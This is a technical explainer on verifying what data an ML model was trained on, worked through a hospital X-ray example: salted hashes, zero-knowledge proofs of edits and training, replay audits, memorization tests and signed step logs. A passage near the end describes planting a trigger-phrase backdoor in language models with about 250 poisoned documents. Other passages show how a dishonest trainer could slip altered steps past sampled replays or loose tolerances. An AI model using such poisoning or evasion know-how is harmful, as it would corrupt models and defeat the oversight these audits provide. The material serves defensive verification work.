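Chen, Liu and Fayek (2026), in *Fine-Grained Traceability for Transparent ML Pipelines*, protect a similar log against later changes. They record whether each sample was used for training, validation or testing, when the software used it, and how it influenced the model at selected checkpoints, then put a Merkle root of the log on a blockchain. A patient could ask whether the model had used their X-ray and check the answer against the root. But if whoever kept the log never entered the X-ray, the root would not reveal the omission.

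### Proving a change to data that stay hidden

To rerun the name removal, the regulator needs the original records, names included, which it may not be allowed to see. A zero-knowledge proof can show that a visible output was made by applying a stated transformation to a hidden input. *zkTax* (2023) applies this to tax records. A taxpayer chooses which fields of a signed record to hide. The software checks the signature against a hash of the full record, then produces the shortened record and a proof that it came from the signed one. The hospital group could use the same method to remove names from patient records.

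Names printed on the X-rays themselves require a proof about pixels. Greiner, Mowery and Soni (2026), in *HyperVerITAS*, treat an image I as a list of pixel values and write many common edits as:

I′ = A·I + e

A is a public matrix of zeros and ones that selects which pixels to keep, and e is a list of values to add. For example, a tiny X-ray might have pixels (90, 200, 210, 85), where the last pixel is part of a name. A keeps the first three pixels and turns the last into 0, and e adds 255 (white) in the last position, giving (90, 200, 210, 255). Two consecutive edits of this form can combine into one, so a single proof covers both.

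The formula also covers converting a colour picture to grey, where e holds the rounding errors. Greiner and colleagues warn that publishing these errors could let someone reconstruct the original picture, so their proof hides e and shows only that its values are small.

The group has to plan for such proofs when it first hashes the data. According to Greiner and colleagues, a zero-knowledge proof that someone knows the 90-megabyte image behind a SHA-256 digest takes far too much computation. One of their methods uses a hash that multiplies the list of pixels by a random matrix, which makes the proof much easier. This hash resists collisions only if the inputs are small numbers, so the proof must also show that every pixel lies between 0 and 255. If the group published only SHA-256 digests at export, the regulator would have no suitable digest to check the proof against.

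On a laptop, HyperVerITAS took 6.6 minutes and 27 gigabytes of memory to prove that one picture was a crop of a signed 33-megapixel original. *ZK-IMG* (2022) took 7.8 seconds to prove a crop from high to standard definition, and 6 milliseconds to check the proof. At those speeds, proving a million pictures would take one computer about 90 days at the lower resolution and more than 12 years at the higher one. The group could divide the work among many computers, or prove only a random sample that the regulator picks.

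The proof would show that the group whited out the stated pixels and changed nothing else. It would not show that this removed every name, but the regulator can check that by inspecting the edited X-rays. It also would not show that the original was a real X-ray. Greiner and colleagues assume that the camera signs each picture, but a hospital group that signs its own files could sign a fake.

*A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) proposes linking proofs across a model's whole life, from collecting data to later removing the data's influence.

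### Paraphrases, embeddings and manual edits

Suppose the group asks a language model to put the reports into plainer words, and "small left pleural effusion" becomes "a little fluid around the left lung". The two phrases share only the word "left", so neither an exact hash nor MinHash would connect them. If the pipeline doesn't record which original each rewritten report came from, someone has to guess later.

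OriginBlame tries to restore lost links with embeddings, lists of numbers that a model computes so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. Xue tested this by replacing a tenth of the letters in 10% of the lines, deleting 5% of the lines and inserting another 5%. Exact hashes identified 85% to 87% of the lines in the edited file, and adding embeddings raised that to 96% to 98%. But lines with random typing errors are much easier to match than paraphrased lines.

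The figures also suggest that the method links too many lines. In the file that began with 100,000 lines, embeddings matched 13,222, although the test had edited only about 10,000. At least 3,000 of the matches must therefore have been among the roughly 5,000 inserted lines. These matches are understandable, because Xue had made the inserted lines by altering copies of existing ones. But in a hospital, thousands of patients have nearly identical reports of a normal chest X-ray, and a similarity match could attach one patient's consent to another's record. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* also urges caution with models that infer missing provenance, because they may hallucinate it.

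Some developers train on embeddings instead of the original text. Digests of embeddings are hard to reproduce because different processors can give slightly different results for the same calculation. Rounding helps, but two nearly equal values can still round differently. At three decimals, 0.12449 becomes 0.124 and 0.12451 becomes 0.125. A verifier should therefore recompute the embeddings from the hashed text and accept small differences, instead of comparing digests of the embeddings. This requires the stage record to include digests of both the text and the model that produced the embeddings.

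Nobody can rerun a manual edit, so if a radiologist changes a label from "none" to "pneumonia", the record should contain the digests before and after, the reason, and the radiologist's signature. This shows who takes responsibility for the change and lets a second radiologist judge whether it was right. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* describes LIFEDATA, a system that uses Git and DVC to keep versions of the data together with the annotation work and information about the annotators.

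### Synthetic data

A digest of synthetic data identifies the text a model generated, but not the data that model was trained on. For example, a model trained on licensed reports and one trained on stolen reports could both write "No acute findings," producing identical files with the same digest.

In *Embedding Provenance in Computer Vision Datasets with JSON-LD*, Vonderhaar, Procko and colleagues (2026) store each picture's history inside the image file. Their example is a picture of two dogs made by the image generator Flux. Its record includes the generator's version, the prompt, the random seed and the sampling settings, so someone with the same software could try to generate the picture again. The record does not cover Flux's training data, and its fields are unchecked. For example, the name entered for the dog picture is "image_of_person". Adding the record changes the file's digest,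 so a developer should add it before hashing.

To trace synthetic X-ray reports further back, the regulator would need a signed statement from the generator's developer with a digest of the generator's training data. If some of those data were also synthetic, it would need another statement for the model that produced them. It could trace the data no further than the first developer who had not published a digest. In one of Xue's experiments, a language model wrote questions and answers about Wikipedia pages, and each answer was linked to a page. The links could not be used to find the text the model had been trained on, although some answers may have depended on it.

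### When a patient withdraws

Suppose a patient with three X-rays withdraws consent. If the group replaces the three records with blank markers, it needs at most 63 hash calculations to update a Merkle tree of a million records. It then has to issue a new manifest with a new root, record count, version number, signature and timestamp.

To remove the three withdrawn records, the group has to rerun deduplication on the archive without them, then repeat the later stages for anything that changed. Deleting the records from each later file isn't enough, because deduplication may have dropped another patient's report that was nearly identical to a withdrawn one, and that report should now return. Shuffling 999,997 records gives a different order from shuffling 1,000,000, even with the same seed, so nearly every batch changes.

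Backups and tools may still hold the withdrawn data. For example, OriginBlame marks an author's records as revoked and then removes them from the training file, but it can restore them from an archive folder, so the group would have to empty that folder as well.

None of this changes the model, which was trained on the old version of the data. The group can retrain it or try machine unlearning, which adjusts an existing model to weaken what it learned from particular records. Xue tried unlearning on a small language model, using OriginBlame to select the records of three Wikipedia contributors. With the more effective of two methods, the model could still complete between 50% and 88% of the answers it was supposed to forget, compared with 76% before unlearning. These are single runs on one model, but they don't justify attaching the new dataset's digest to the old model after unlearning.

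The old digests also remain in manifests, logs and other people's files. A Merkle root alone reveals practically nothing about one record among a million. But if the hashes of single records are listed, anyone who has a copy of the patient's X-ray and the other fields can hash them and find out whether the record was in the dataset. Comparing the old and new lists would also show that it had since been removed.

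Short values are even easier to recover. Chen and colleagues replace each person's identifier with its plain SHA-256 hash. If a hospital uses eight-digit patient numbers, an ordinary laptop can hash all 100 million possibilities within about a minute. Randomly assigned identifiers would avoid this. C2PA's signed credentials for media carry a similar risk. As *Soft Redaction of Image Provenance via Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026) explains, someone can remove a field from a credential, but its hash stays in the signed part so that others can see the removal. If that hash is unsalted, a reader could recover a date of birth from it by hashing every possible date.

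To prepare for withdrawals, the group can add a separate secret salt to each record before hashing it. When a patient withdraws, the group deletes the record and its salt but keeps the hash. In the earlier tree of four records, the regulator could still compute h1, h2 and h4 from the remaining records and their salts, take h3 from the group, and check the old root. Without the deleted salt, nobody can test whether h3 belongs to a particular patient. The regulator can no longer inspect the third record, so it should compare the number of missing records with the number of withdrawal requests. Otherwise the group could invent withdrawals to hide records it had no right to use.

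## Testing whether a model was trained on the hashed data

The hospital group's signed statement lists a dataset digest and a model digest, but nobody can calculate one from the other. Anyone can hash two unrelated files and sign the pair. If the regulator recomputed both digests and they matched the statement, it would learn only that it has the files the group named.

To test the link, the regulator has to examine the computation that turned records into weights. Training consists of many small steps. At each step, the software takes a batch of records, measures the model's error on them (the loss), calculates how changing each weight would change that error (the gradient), and adjusts the weights. With 1,000,000 records, batches of 32 and ten passes, the group's run has 312,500 steps. The regulator can repeat all of them, repeat a few, or look for traces that the records left in saved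 copies of the model.

### Retraining the whole model

*Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks* (Berghoff, 2020) describes the most direct test. The trainer builds a hash tree over the network's design, its starting weights, the training rules, the hash of each record and the order of the records in training, then signs the root. The verifier checks the records against their hashes, repeats the training from the same starting weights, and compares the final weights with the submitted model. An exact match would also be strong evidence against undeclared data, because extra records would almost certainly have changed the weights. It would not rule out undeclared data that had already influenced the starting weights.

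Retraining a model takes as much computing power as training it did. Choi and colleagues point out that a government that checked every model this way would need as much computing power as all the developers combined.

Hardware noise is a further obstacle. Computers round each result to a limited number of digits, so the order of additions can change the sum. In Python, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, but 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A GPU adds many numbers in parallel, and the order can differ between GPU types or between two runs on the same GPU. Later steps build on these tiny differences. According to *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026), two runs that differ only in such effects end with meaningfully different models. An honest hospital group and an honest regulator could therefore follow the same recipe and get completely different model digests.

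Developers can remove this noise, but doing so usually slows training. *DASH* (2026) describes deterministic training as increasingly standard in industry, although it can lower throughput by up to 37.9%. *DASH* recovers some of the lost speed by rescheduling one part of the calculation, which then runs up to 1.28 times faster. Training that is deterministic on one system may still produce different bits on another. PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, guarantees the same bits only within one release on one platform.

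A regulator whose GPUs differ from the trainer's needs a method that works across hardware. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) describes one in which the trainer calculates with extra digits and then rounds, which removes most of the small differences between GPUs' results. The trainer also shares rounding decisions with the auditor, in this case the regulator, so that both can round borderline values the same way. The researchers used this method to reproduce exactly the training of an image model with 23 million weights and a language model with 117 million weights on three types of NVIDIA GPU.

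*OPEN-1B* (2026) goes further, with a language model whose entire training run can be reproduced bit for bit on ordinary processors, NVIDIA GPUs and Apple GPUs. Its developers released the data, the code and a checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) for every 100 steps, so anyone can rerun any step on a home computer. The main matrix calculations run several times slower than in ordinary training, and the library that makes them reproducible is proprietary. *CertiSum* (2026) addresses the same problem for MXFP4, a 4-bit number format. These projects qualify Choi and colleagues' 2023 claim that hardware noise makes identical final weights impossible. If the hospital group trained this way, the regulator could just compare digests. Most models are still trained the ordinary way, so most tests have to tolerate some noise.

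### Replaying part of the run

Berghoff also proposes a partial check that takes less work. The trainer saves checkpoints during the run and includes them in the hash tree, along with the records used between each checkpoint and the next. The verifier picks some of these stretches at random and checks whether training from the earlier checkpoint on the listed records produces the later one. The trainer has to hand over records only for those stretches.

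A partial check can miss a cheating trainer. If a run has m stretches, the trainer has falsified a of them, and the verifier replays v, the chance that none of the false ones comes up is about

(1 − a/m)ᵛ

If 5 of 2,500 stretches are false and the verifier replays 50, the trainer escapes detection about 90% of the time. To cut that to 5%, the verifier would have to replay roughly 45% of the run. A stretch that nobody replays may also contain far more training than the record lists.

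*Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) describes a similar check, meant to let the owner of a stolen model prove they trained it and let customers verify training they paid others to do. The trainer logs checkpoints, the batch used at each step and signatures of the data, and the verifier reruns a selection of the steps. The method aims to make faking a log require at least as much computing as honest training. That may be enough to settle who owns a model, but a hospital group hiding its use of forbidden records might be willing to pay for a second training run to produce a false log.

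Because replays are noisy, the verifier must decide how large a difference to accept. A common measure divides the distance between the replayed and reported weights by the distance the weights moved during the replay. Suppose a model has one weight, which starts at 1.000. If the trainer reports 1.100 and the replay gives 1.101, the error is 0.001 divided by 0.101, or about 1%. Researchers have constructed false transcripts that pass such checks, but *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (2024) found that existing forgeries usually leave errors far above the noise in honest replays, though results were inconsistent for forgeries that alter only one record in a batch.

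The tolerance can be very loose. In *SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026), a verifying scientist replays stretches of their own run and sets the tolerance at ten times the largest error. For a small image classifier, the tolerance ranged from 5% to 84%. At 84%, the reported weights could be wrong by most of the distance they had moved and still pass. The regulator should therefore ask for the tolerance as well as the result, especially for an X-ray model, which is also an image classifier.

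Nguyen and colleagues tested runs in which the trainer had skipped part of the training and made up the missing records. With ten replays per run, 31% to 49% of these runs passed when 10% of the training was missing, 2% to 4% passed when 30% was missing, and none passed when 50% was missing. Catching at least 95% of the runs with 10% missing would take 29 replays per run. A single altered stretch of training would have a 1.5% to 12% chance of being replayed.

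Another experiment tested whether the cheating could be detected without any replay, using gradient statistics that the trainer reported. The made-up runs looked almost exactly like honest ones, so the best detector did little better than chance. The verifier therefore needs evidence the trainer can't simply make up.

The group should commit to the whole run before it learns which stretches the regulator will replay, because once it knows the checks are over, it can cheat for the rest of the run. Each stretch must also begin with the weights that ended the one before it, and the last must end with the submitted model. Otherwise the group could commit to an honest run and submit a different model. Nguyen and colleagues note that their protocol does not yet require this, although comparing the committed hashes would be enough to check it.

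The method takes 1.5 to 2.3 times as much computation as retraining the model, mainly because the verifier also trains a reference model. Replaying ten stretches of training takes under 1.5 seconds, but the largest model tested had only about 500,000 weights.

### Tying the run to one dataset

Choi and colleagues set a stricter requirement than Jia and colleagues, because a Proof-of-Training-Data has to withstand a trainer who can use much more compute than the original run took. The chances of rejecting a true report and of accepting a false one must both be far below one half. The trainer hands over a training transcript, which must meet two conditions. Training on the declared data must have produced the checkpoints (faithfulness), and the trainer must be unable to find another dataset that would produce the same final weights through honest training (uniqueness).

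Uniqueness fails if the trainer can choose the starting weights and the order of the data freely. In the extreme case, a transcript could begin with the finished model and leave nothing to train. To prevent this, Choi and colleagues calculate both from a seed that depends on the dataset:

s = H(H(d₁) ∘ H(d₂) ∘ … ∘ H(dₐ) ∘ s_rand)

Here d₁ to dₐ are the records, H is a hash function, and ∘ joins values end to end. The trainer chooses s_rand, a 32-bit number, to allow several experiments on the same data. One public generator turns s into starting weights, and another turns it into an order for the records. Anyone with the records' hashes can repeat the calculation without seeing the records.

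Suppose the hospital group trains on its million records and later claims to have used a version with one label changed. The changed version gives a different seed and so a different order. With 31,250 batches in each pass, any given record has about a 1 in 31,250 chance of landing in the same batch. The group's checkpoints would fit the order used in training but not the new one. The seed also makes it hard to design a record that pushes the model in a chosen direction, because the trainer has to fix the data before it knows what the model's weights will be when it trains on each record.

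The hospital group starts from another developer's model, so the seed can determine only the order of the training data and the initial weights of any new layers. The regulator should get the base model's digest from that developer, because the group could otherwise train on forbidden records first and present the result as its starting point.

### Looking for memorized records

Choi and colleagues check faithfulness with little compute by using the fact that a model briefly does better on records it has just seen. They define memorization as the average loss on held-out records minus the loss on the record being tested. The held-out records are the last ones in the order set by the seed, so the trainer can't handpick them.

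For example, a record that the model saw between two checkpoints might give these values:

| | Earlier checkpoint | Later checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss on held-out records | 3.20 | 3.15 |
| Loss on this record | 3.19 | 3.05 |
| Memorization | 0.01 | 0.10 |

A single record is weak evidence, but the average over many records should jump at the first checkpoint after their place in the training order. If the jump is missing or comes at a different checkpoint, the transcript is suspect.

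In the main experiment, the researchers trained GPT-2, a language model with 124 million weights, on about 8.8 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of web text. They saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps, which divided the data into 18 segments of about 490 million tokens. Memorization of each segment was highest at the checkpoint right after it and then faded. They saw the same pattern in Pythia, a family of public models whose developers released the order of the training data, and it was clearer in larger models. The pattern was weaker near the end of training, when the weights change more slowly.

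Testing 1% of the data in each segment adds 1.3% to the computation of the original run. Replaying one of the 18 segments adds another 5.6%.

The tests detected transcripts that joined two separate runs, because the weights changed abruptly at the join and the model showed no memorization of the earlier data. They also detected checkpoints that training had not produced, because these lacked the usual jump in memorization.

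A related test puts an upper limit on how much declared data a trainer skipped. It uses the memorization gain below which a tenth of held-out records fall. Skipped records should behave like held-out ones, so about a tenth of them should fall below it too. If 4% of all the records in a segment fall below it, the trainer skipped at most about 40% of the segment. In trials, the test consistently distinguished honest training from training that left out 5%, 50% or 95% of a segment. The test is relevant if the group overstates the range of its patients, but the regulator would need a replay to confirm that the group had skipped any records.

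Undeclared additions are harder to find, since the verifier doesn't know which records to test. Choi and colleagues enlarged a single segment, either by 50% with web text or by 5% with computer code. The memorization test found nothing unusual, but the weights had moved further than in neighbouring segments, and replaying the segment with only the declared data gave clearly different weights. A smaller addition might not stand out enough for anyone to replay the segment. Even 5% of a segment is about 25 million tokens, so these experiments don't show that the method could find a few hundred undeclared documents.

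The protocol also requires the group to show the regulator its data, code and weights. It doesn't work for reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from its own attempts, because the trainer doesn't know the data in advance. All the experiments used language models, mostly with a single pass over the data. The researchers expect that the tests may need changes for image models trained with many passes over fewer records, such as the hospital group's model, which was trained with ten passes over its X-rays.

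### A signed record of every update

Liu and Sharma move most of the checking to the trainer's computer. An attesting program runs beside the training software and adds a signed record to a chain at every step. For one batch of X-rays, it would:

1. Record a short summary of the weights, a hash of the optimizer state (the running averages that many training methods keep) and a hash of the batch.
2. Let the training software carry out the step, then record the new weights and optimizer state in the same way.
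3. Calculate a random-looking number from these entries and the earlier chain to decide whether to replay the step. In the main tests, it replayed 1% of steps.
4. If it replays the step, run the declared training code again on the same inputs and compare the results.
5. Sign the record with a key that it uses only once, and link it to the previous record.

The verifier checks that the signatures are valid, that every step starts where the last one ended, that the program replayed the steps it should have, and that the final summary matches the submitted model. This takes one processor core and no retraining. Each record ties the hash of a batch to a particular change in the weights, which a signed pair of digests can't do. The batch entries also include hashes of short passages, so a verifier can later search for a particular text.

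Hashing every weight in full at every step would be slow, so the program first reduces the weights to a "sketch" by multiplying them by fixed random numbers and adding up the results. If a row of weights is (3, −3, 6) and the fixed numbers are (1/3, 2/3, 2/3), the sketch is 1 − 2 + 4 = 3. Changing any one weight changes the sketch, but changing two can leave it the same, as with (5, −4, 6), which also gives 3. With l independent sums per row, a change must affect at least l + 1 weights in that row to go unnoticed.

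The sketch therefore has a weaker mathematical guarantee than an ordinary cryptographic hash. If a replayed step differs only in weights that the sketch misses, the program may have to rely on comparing one randomly chosen weight, which could easily miss the change in a model with two billion weights. But undeclared records would normally also alter the optimizer state, which the program compares in full. In tests on a model with 100 million weights, Liu and Sharma could not meaningfully change the model's behaviour without changing the sketch, even when they optimized the changes to avoid this.

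They tested the system on language models with 100 million to 2 billion weights. For the largest, which had 2.02 billion, the system made training take at most 1.19 times as long and use at most 1.11 times as much memory. Unlike the memorization test, the system reliably detected undeclared additions as well as missing data. In these tests, the altered data were spread evenly over the run.

The guarantee assumes that nobody can forge the attesting program's output, even though the program runs on a computer the trainer controls. The practical version scrambles the program's code to hide its keys, and runs it in the same Python process as the trainer's software. Liu and Sharma asked an AI agent to forge a certificate, and it failed after eight hours, but they did not carry out a full professional security audit. Someone who extracted the keys could sign a certificate for any training history,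 and the certificate would then be no better evidence than the hospital group's own statement. Zero-knowledge proofs or trusted hardware could replace the scrambled code.

The verifier must also count abandoned runs as failures. Otherwise the group could keep restarting until the program happened to replay none of the altered steps. The starting model needs a separate check, for the same reason as before. The training code needs one too, because it could contain hidden training data. The system therefore measures the size of the compiled code and signs the result.

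### Comparing gradients

*OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) considers a customer who pays a cloud provider to fine-tune a model. The customer first publishes Merkle roots of the data and the starting model, along with the data order, random seeds and settings. The provider trains the model, saves its state at regular intervals and publishes a Merkle root of those states. A committee then replays the training for intervals chosen by an unpredictable random draw. In the hospital case, the group under suspicion also supplies the data, so the regulator would have to make it publish its dataset root before training.

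The committee calculates one gradient from the replayed weights and another from the reported weights, using the same batch, and compares the two. It doesn't compare the weights directly because a single distance over all of them can hide a small change aimed at a few. OVIG checks the full range of gradient differences and rejects an interval if they exceed limits set by honest replays on different GPUs. In tests with those limits, the committee would have rejected at most 0.433% of honest steps. The deployed version triples the limits to allow for other conditions.

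To compare the methods, the researchers had a dishonest provider steer a model towards chosen wrong answers as strongly as each check allowed. On Qwen3-4B, a language model with 4 billion weights, the provider succeeded in 86% of cases both when nobody checked and when the verifier used only a memorization test. It never succeeded against OVIG. Measuring the distance between weights stopped every attempt when the verifier compared every step, but none when it compared only every 2,000th step. On an image classifier, 60% of attempts passed the distance test even when the verifier compared every step. The comparison left out the segment replays that Choi and colleagues use alongside their memorization test, so it doesn't measure their whole protocol.

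These success rates apply only to intervals that the committee replays. In their cost estimate, Su and colleagues assume a million steps, intervals of 2,000 steps and a committee of five that replays 5% of the intervals, which adds 14.3% to the computing cost. The committee replays 25 of 500 intervals, so it has a 95% chance of missing a single altered one. OVIG relies on a deposit to deter cheating, and the provider loses money if a replay fails. In the example, the deposit must be about $493 if the committee replays 5% of the intervals, or about $2,436 if it replays 1%. A provider that stood to gain more from cheating would need a larger deposit.

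The four approaches differ in who does the checking and what the regulator has to trust:

| Approach | Who replays | What they compare | Weights trained in the tests | Reported cost | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choi and colleagues | Verifier | Memorization, then weights | 124 million | 1.3% of training, plus replays | Verifier may see the data, code and model |
| Liu and Sharma | Program on the trainer's computer | Weight sketches and optimizer state | Up to 2.02 billion | Up to 19% more time and 11% more memory | Nobody can forge the program's output |
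| Su and colleagues | Committee | Gradients | 24.9 million in the cost test | 14.3% more computing | Most committee members are honest |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Another scientist | Weights | Up to about 500,000 | 1.5 to 2.3 times a retraining | Verifying scientist is honest |

### How many altered steps escape

Suppose a verifier replays each step independently with probability p, and a replay always exposes an altered step. The chance that a altered steps all escape is (1 − p)ᵃ:

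| Altered steps | 1% replayed | 5% replayed | 10% replayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 95% | 90% |
| 10 | 90% | 60% | 35% |
| 100 | 37% | 0.6% | 0.003% |
| 250 | 8% | 0.0003% | Practically zero |

These figures don't depend on the length of the run. Replaying 1% of the hospital group's 312,500 steps means about 3,125 replays, but if only one step is false, the replays will still miss it 99% of the time.

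If the hospital group added 50,000 undeclared X-rays in batches of 32, it would alter about 1,560 steps. The chance that replaying 1% of steps would miss all of them is less than one in a million. If the group secretly kept three X-rays from a patient who had withdrawn consent and used each once in every pass, it would alter at most 30 steps and go undetected about 74% of the time. Replay at this rate is good evidence against large undeclared datasets, but not against the use of a few X-rays from one patient.

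A few hundred documents can be enough to plant a backdoor in a language model. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million to 13 billion weights on data that included documents teaching them to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The attack worked with 250 documents at every size tested, even though the largest models saw more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. It failed with 100 documents. For the 13-billion-weight model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens.

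A rule that accepts small percentages of undeclared data would therefore become less safe as datasets grow. If the 250 documents fell in 250 different training steps, replaying 1% of steps would catch at least one of them about 92% of the time. Replaying about 1.8% would increase that to 99%.

The verifier's odds are worse if the poisoned documents share training steps. With ten in each, only 25 steps would be false, and replaying 1% of steps would miss all of them 78% of the time. In a separate experiment, Souly and colleagues found that an attack needed more poisoned documents when each batch contained many of them. They suspect that the poison has to appear in a certain number of updates, but they did not establish the minimum, so a verifier can't yet calculate a safe replay rate from their results.

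The chance of catching altered steps also depends on whether the verifier samples single steps or longer intervals. If all 250 altered steps fell within one of OVIG's 2,000-step intervals, a 5% audit would miss them 95% of the time. Sampling single steps independently at the same rate would almost certainly catch at least one. The program that Liu and Sharma describe can sample single steps because it runs during training, when the earlier weights are still available. A verifier who arrives later has to start from a saved checkpoint. In OVIG's example, saving one for every step would take 90.6 tebibytes, compared with 46.5 gibibytes for one every 2,000 steps.

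All these figures apply to documents that the developer leaves out of its declaration. An honest developer that unknowingly collected planted documents would declare them with the rest of its data and pass every replay.

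## Proving training on data the verifier may not see

To replay a single training step, the regulator needs the 32 X-rays in the batch, and the patients' consent forms may not let the hospital group share them. The group could keep the X-rays and send only their hashes. Whether that protects the patients depends on how easily someone can guess what went into each hash.

### Guessing a record from its hash

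An attacker can recover a hashed birth date the same way as the eight-digit patient numbers earlier, by hashing every possibility, since a century has only about 36,500 dates. Hashing several fields together doesn't add much protection. Date of birth, sex and one of 10,000 postcodes make about 730 million combinations, and a laptop that hashes 100 million values a minute can try them all in under eight minutes. In a country of 20 million people, nearly everyone would be the only person with their combination.

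Staff of the US Federal Trade Commission warned in July 2024 that hashing does not make data anonymous, because a hash can still be used to identify and track a person.

The secret salts that help with withdrawals also prevent this guessing. If the group publishes H(salt ∘ record), an attacker must also guess the salt, and a 256-bit salt has 2²⁵⁶ possible values. The group can open this hiding commitment later by handing over the record and its salt. For a million records, the salts take up 32 megabytes.

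Each record needs its own secret salt. If the group published one salt for the whole dataset, an attacker would only have to hash the 36,500 dates again with that salt in front. A single secret salt would stop outsiders from guessing, but patients with the same birth date would still have the same digest, and a leak of the salt would expose every patient's birth date.

Salting also stops honest people from matching records. Two hospitals that salt the same X-ray separately get unrelated digests, so they can't compare digests to find patients they share. The regulator can no longer compare training digests with test digests to look for overlap, or check the list for patients who have withdrawn. The group can still give a patient the salt for her X-ray and an inclusion proof, so that she can confirm the X-ray is in the dataset without learning about anyone else's.

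### What a proof of training states

Salted hashes tell the regulator nothing about how the group used the records it keeps closed. A zero-knowledge proof of training can. Melissaris, Polychroniadou and colleagues (2026), in *ZKBoost*, give a compact definition for XGBoost, a popular program that builds prediction models out of decision trees. In slightly simplified notation, the trainer proves that it knows a dataset D, a model M and two random values ρ and r for which

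C_D = Com(D; ρ)

C_M = Com(M; r)

M = Train(D)

The regulator sees the commitments C_D and C_M and the public training algorithm, Train. The random values serve as salts. An accepted proof means that running Train on the data behind C_D produces the model behind C_M, and the regulator learns nothing else about the model or the data.

For a neural network, the hospital group starts by committing to the records and the starting weights. SHA-256 is too slow for such proofs, as it was for the edited X-rays, so designers of proof systems often use hash functions such as Poseidon2, which are built to need little arithmetic. The group could publish two Merkle roots, one made with SHA-256 and one with Poseidon2. If the regulator may see a few records, it can pick some at random and check them against both roots.

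Next, the group writes every training step as a list of equations, called an arithmetic circuit. Take a model with one weight, w, which predicts w·x from an input x. The correct answer is y, and the learning rate (how far each step moves the weight) is 1/4. One step is:

```
p   = w · x          prediction
e   = p − y          error
g   = e · x          gradient
4w' = 4w − g         new weight w'
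```

With w = 3, x = 2 and y = 4, the prediction is 6, the error 2 and the gradient 4, so the new weight is 2. The regulator knows the equations, and the group commits to the numbers and proves that they satisfy them. A real training step has far more equations, and some functions, such as exponentials, are hard to express as additions and multiplications. For these functions, the proof system uses a public table of correct inputs and outputs, and the group proves that each pair it used is in the table.

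Proof systems calculate with whole numbers modulo a large prime, which a cheating trainer can exploit. For example, 103 and 2 are equal modulo 101, so an error of 103 could pass for an error of 2. Melissaris and colleagues found gaps in earlier proofs of training that let a trainer deviate from the correct calculation. Their protocol also requires the trainer to prove that intermediate values stay within a safe range.

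### Checking a long sum in a few rounds

If the regulator had to check each equation separately, a proof would save it no work. Many proof systems therefore use the sumcheck protocol, which suits neural networks because most of their arithmetic consists of long sums.

Suppose the group has committed to the four numbers 2, 3, 5 and 10 and claims that they add up to 20. It writes them as one formula,

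f(x, y) = 2 + 3x + y + 4xy

which gives the four numbers when x and y are 0 or 1. The check then goes like this:

1. The group adds up the two cases y = 0 and y = 1 and sends the result, 5 + 10x. The regulator puts in x = 0 and x = 1, gets 5 and 15, and confirms that they add up to 20.
2. The regulator picks a random value, say x = 7. The group's first formula gives 75 there. The group now sends f(7, y), which is 23 + 29y. Its values at 0 and 1 are 23 and 52, which add up to 75.
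3. The regulator picks y = 4, for which the second formula gives 139. The group opens its commitment at the single point f(7, 4), and the answer is also 139.

If the group had claimed a total of 21, it would have needed to send a wrong formula in the first round. Two different straight lines cross at most once, so the wrong formula would almost certainly give a different value from the right one at the regulator's random point. To hide the difference, the group would need another wrong formula, and the last check against the commitment would expose it. With only 101 possible values, a cheating group might escape detection by luck, but proof systems use enormous primes or repeat the test.

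Each round halves the number of terms, so a sum of a million terms takes 20 rounds. As the sum gets longer, the regulator's work grows slowly, but the group still has to go through every term. The plain version above reveals something about the hidden numbers, so zero-knowledge versions add random masks. To avoid a live exchange, software can take the "random" values from a hash of everything the group has sent so far, and anyone can check the proof later.

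### Folding the steps together

The hospital group's run has 312,500 steps, and the regulator doesn't want 312,500 proofs. Folding combines them. In the example above, a correct step makes 4w' − 4w + g equal to zero. Call this value a₁ for one step and a₂ for the next. The group receives a random number r and proves only that

a₁ + r·a₂ = 0

If either step is wrong, at most one value of r makes the sum zero. The group can fold in later steps the same way. Equations that multiply two hidden numbers need extra terms, but the principle is the same. *ZKPROV* (Namazi, Nemecek and Ayday, 2025) uses a folding system called HyperNova, whose proof stays the same size however many steps it covers.

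The proof must also show that each step starts from the weights the previous step produced and uses a batch from the committed dataset. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* adds rules for choosing the batch. The trainer can follow a public order that anyone can reproduce, or prove that it followed the rules while hiding which records it picked. The proof can also enforce quotas, such as a limit on how much one source contributes to each pass.

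A proof of every step supports the completeness claim better than any partial replay does, because training on an undeclared X-ray would change a gradient and the equations would no longer hold. The regulator still has to check the starting weights and the training code separately, as with replays.

### What existing systems prove, and at what cost

In 2023, Garg and colleagues built a proof of training for logistic regression, a simple statistical model with no hidden layers. Later systems such as zkDL and Kaizen handle neural networks. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that Kaizen takes about 15 minutes to prove one training step for VGG-11, an image classifier. *Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness* (Tan, Gascón and colleagues, 2026) estimates that proving VGG-11 training step by step, for 150 full passes over the data, would take 118,671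 hours, or more than 13 years.

Several newer systems are far faster because they prove something else:

| System | What the proof shows | Model | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaizen (2024) | Every training step was correct | VGG-11 | About 15 minutes per step |
| Namazi and colleagues (2025) | The model is bound to an authorised dataset | Language models | Under 1 second |
| *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) | Every fine-tuning step was correct | Language model with small adapters | 16.8 to 31.2 seconds per step; final proof of 4 to 6 MB, checked in under 0.2 seconds |
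| Melissaris and colleagues (2026) | The trees are what XGBoost produces from the data | Decision trees | 3 to 6 times faster than an earlier system on random forests |
| Tan, Gascón and colleagues (2026) | The model has a certain stability score on the data | VGG-11 | 89 minutes |
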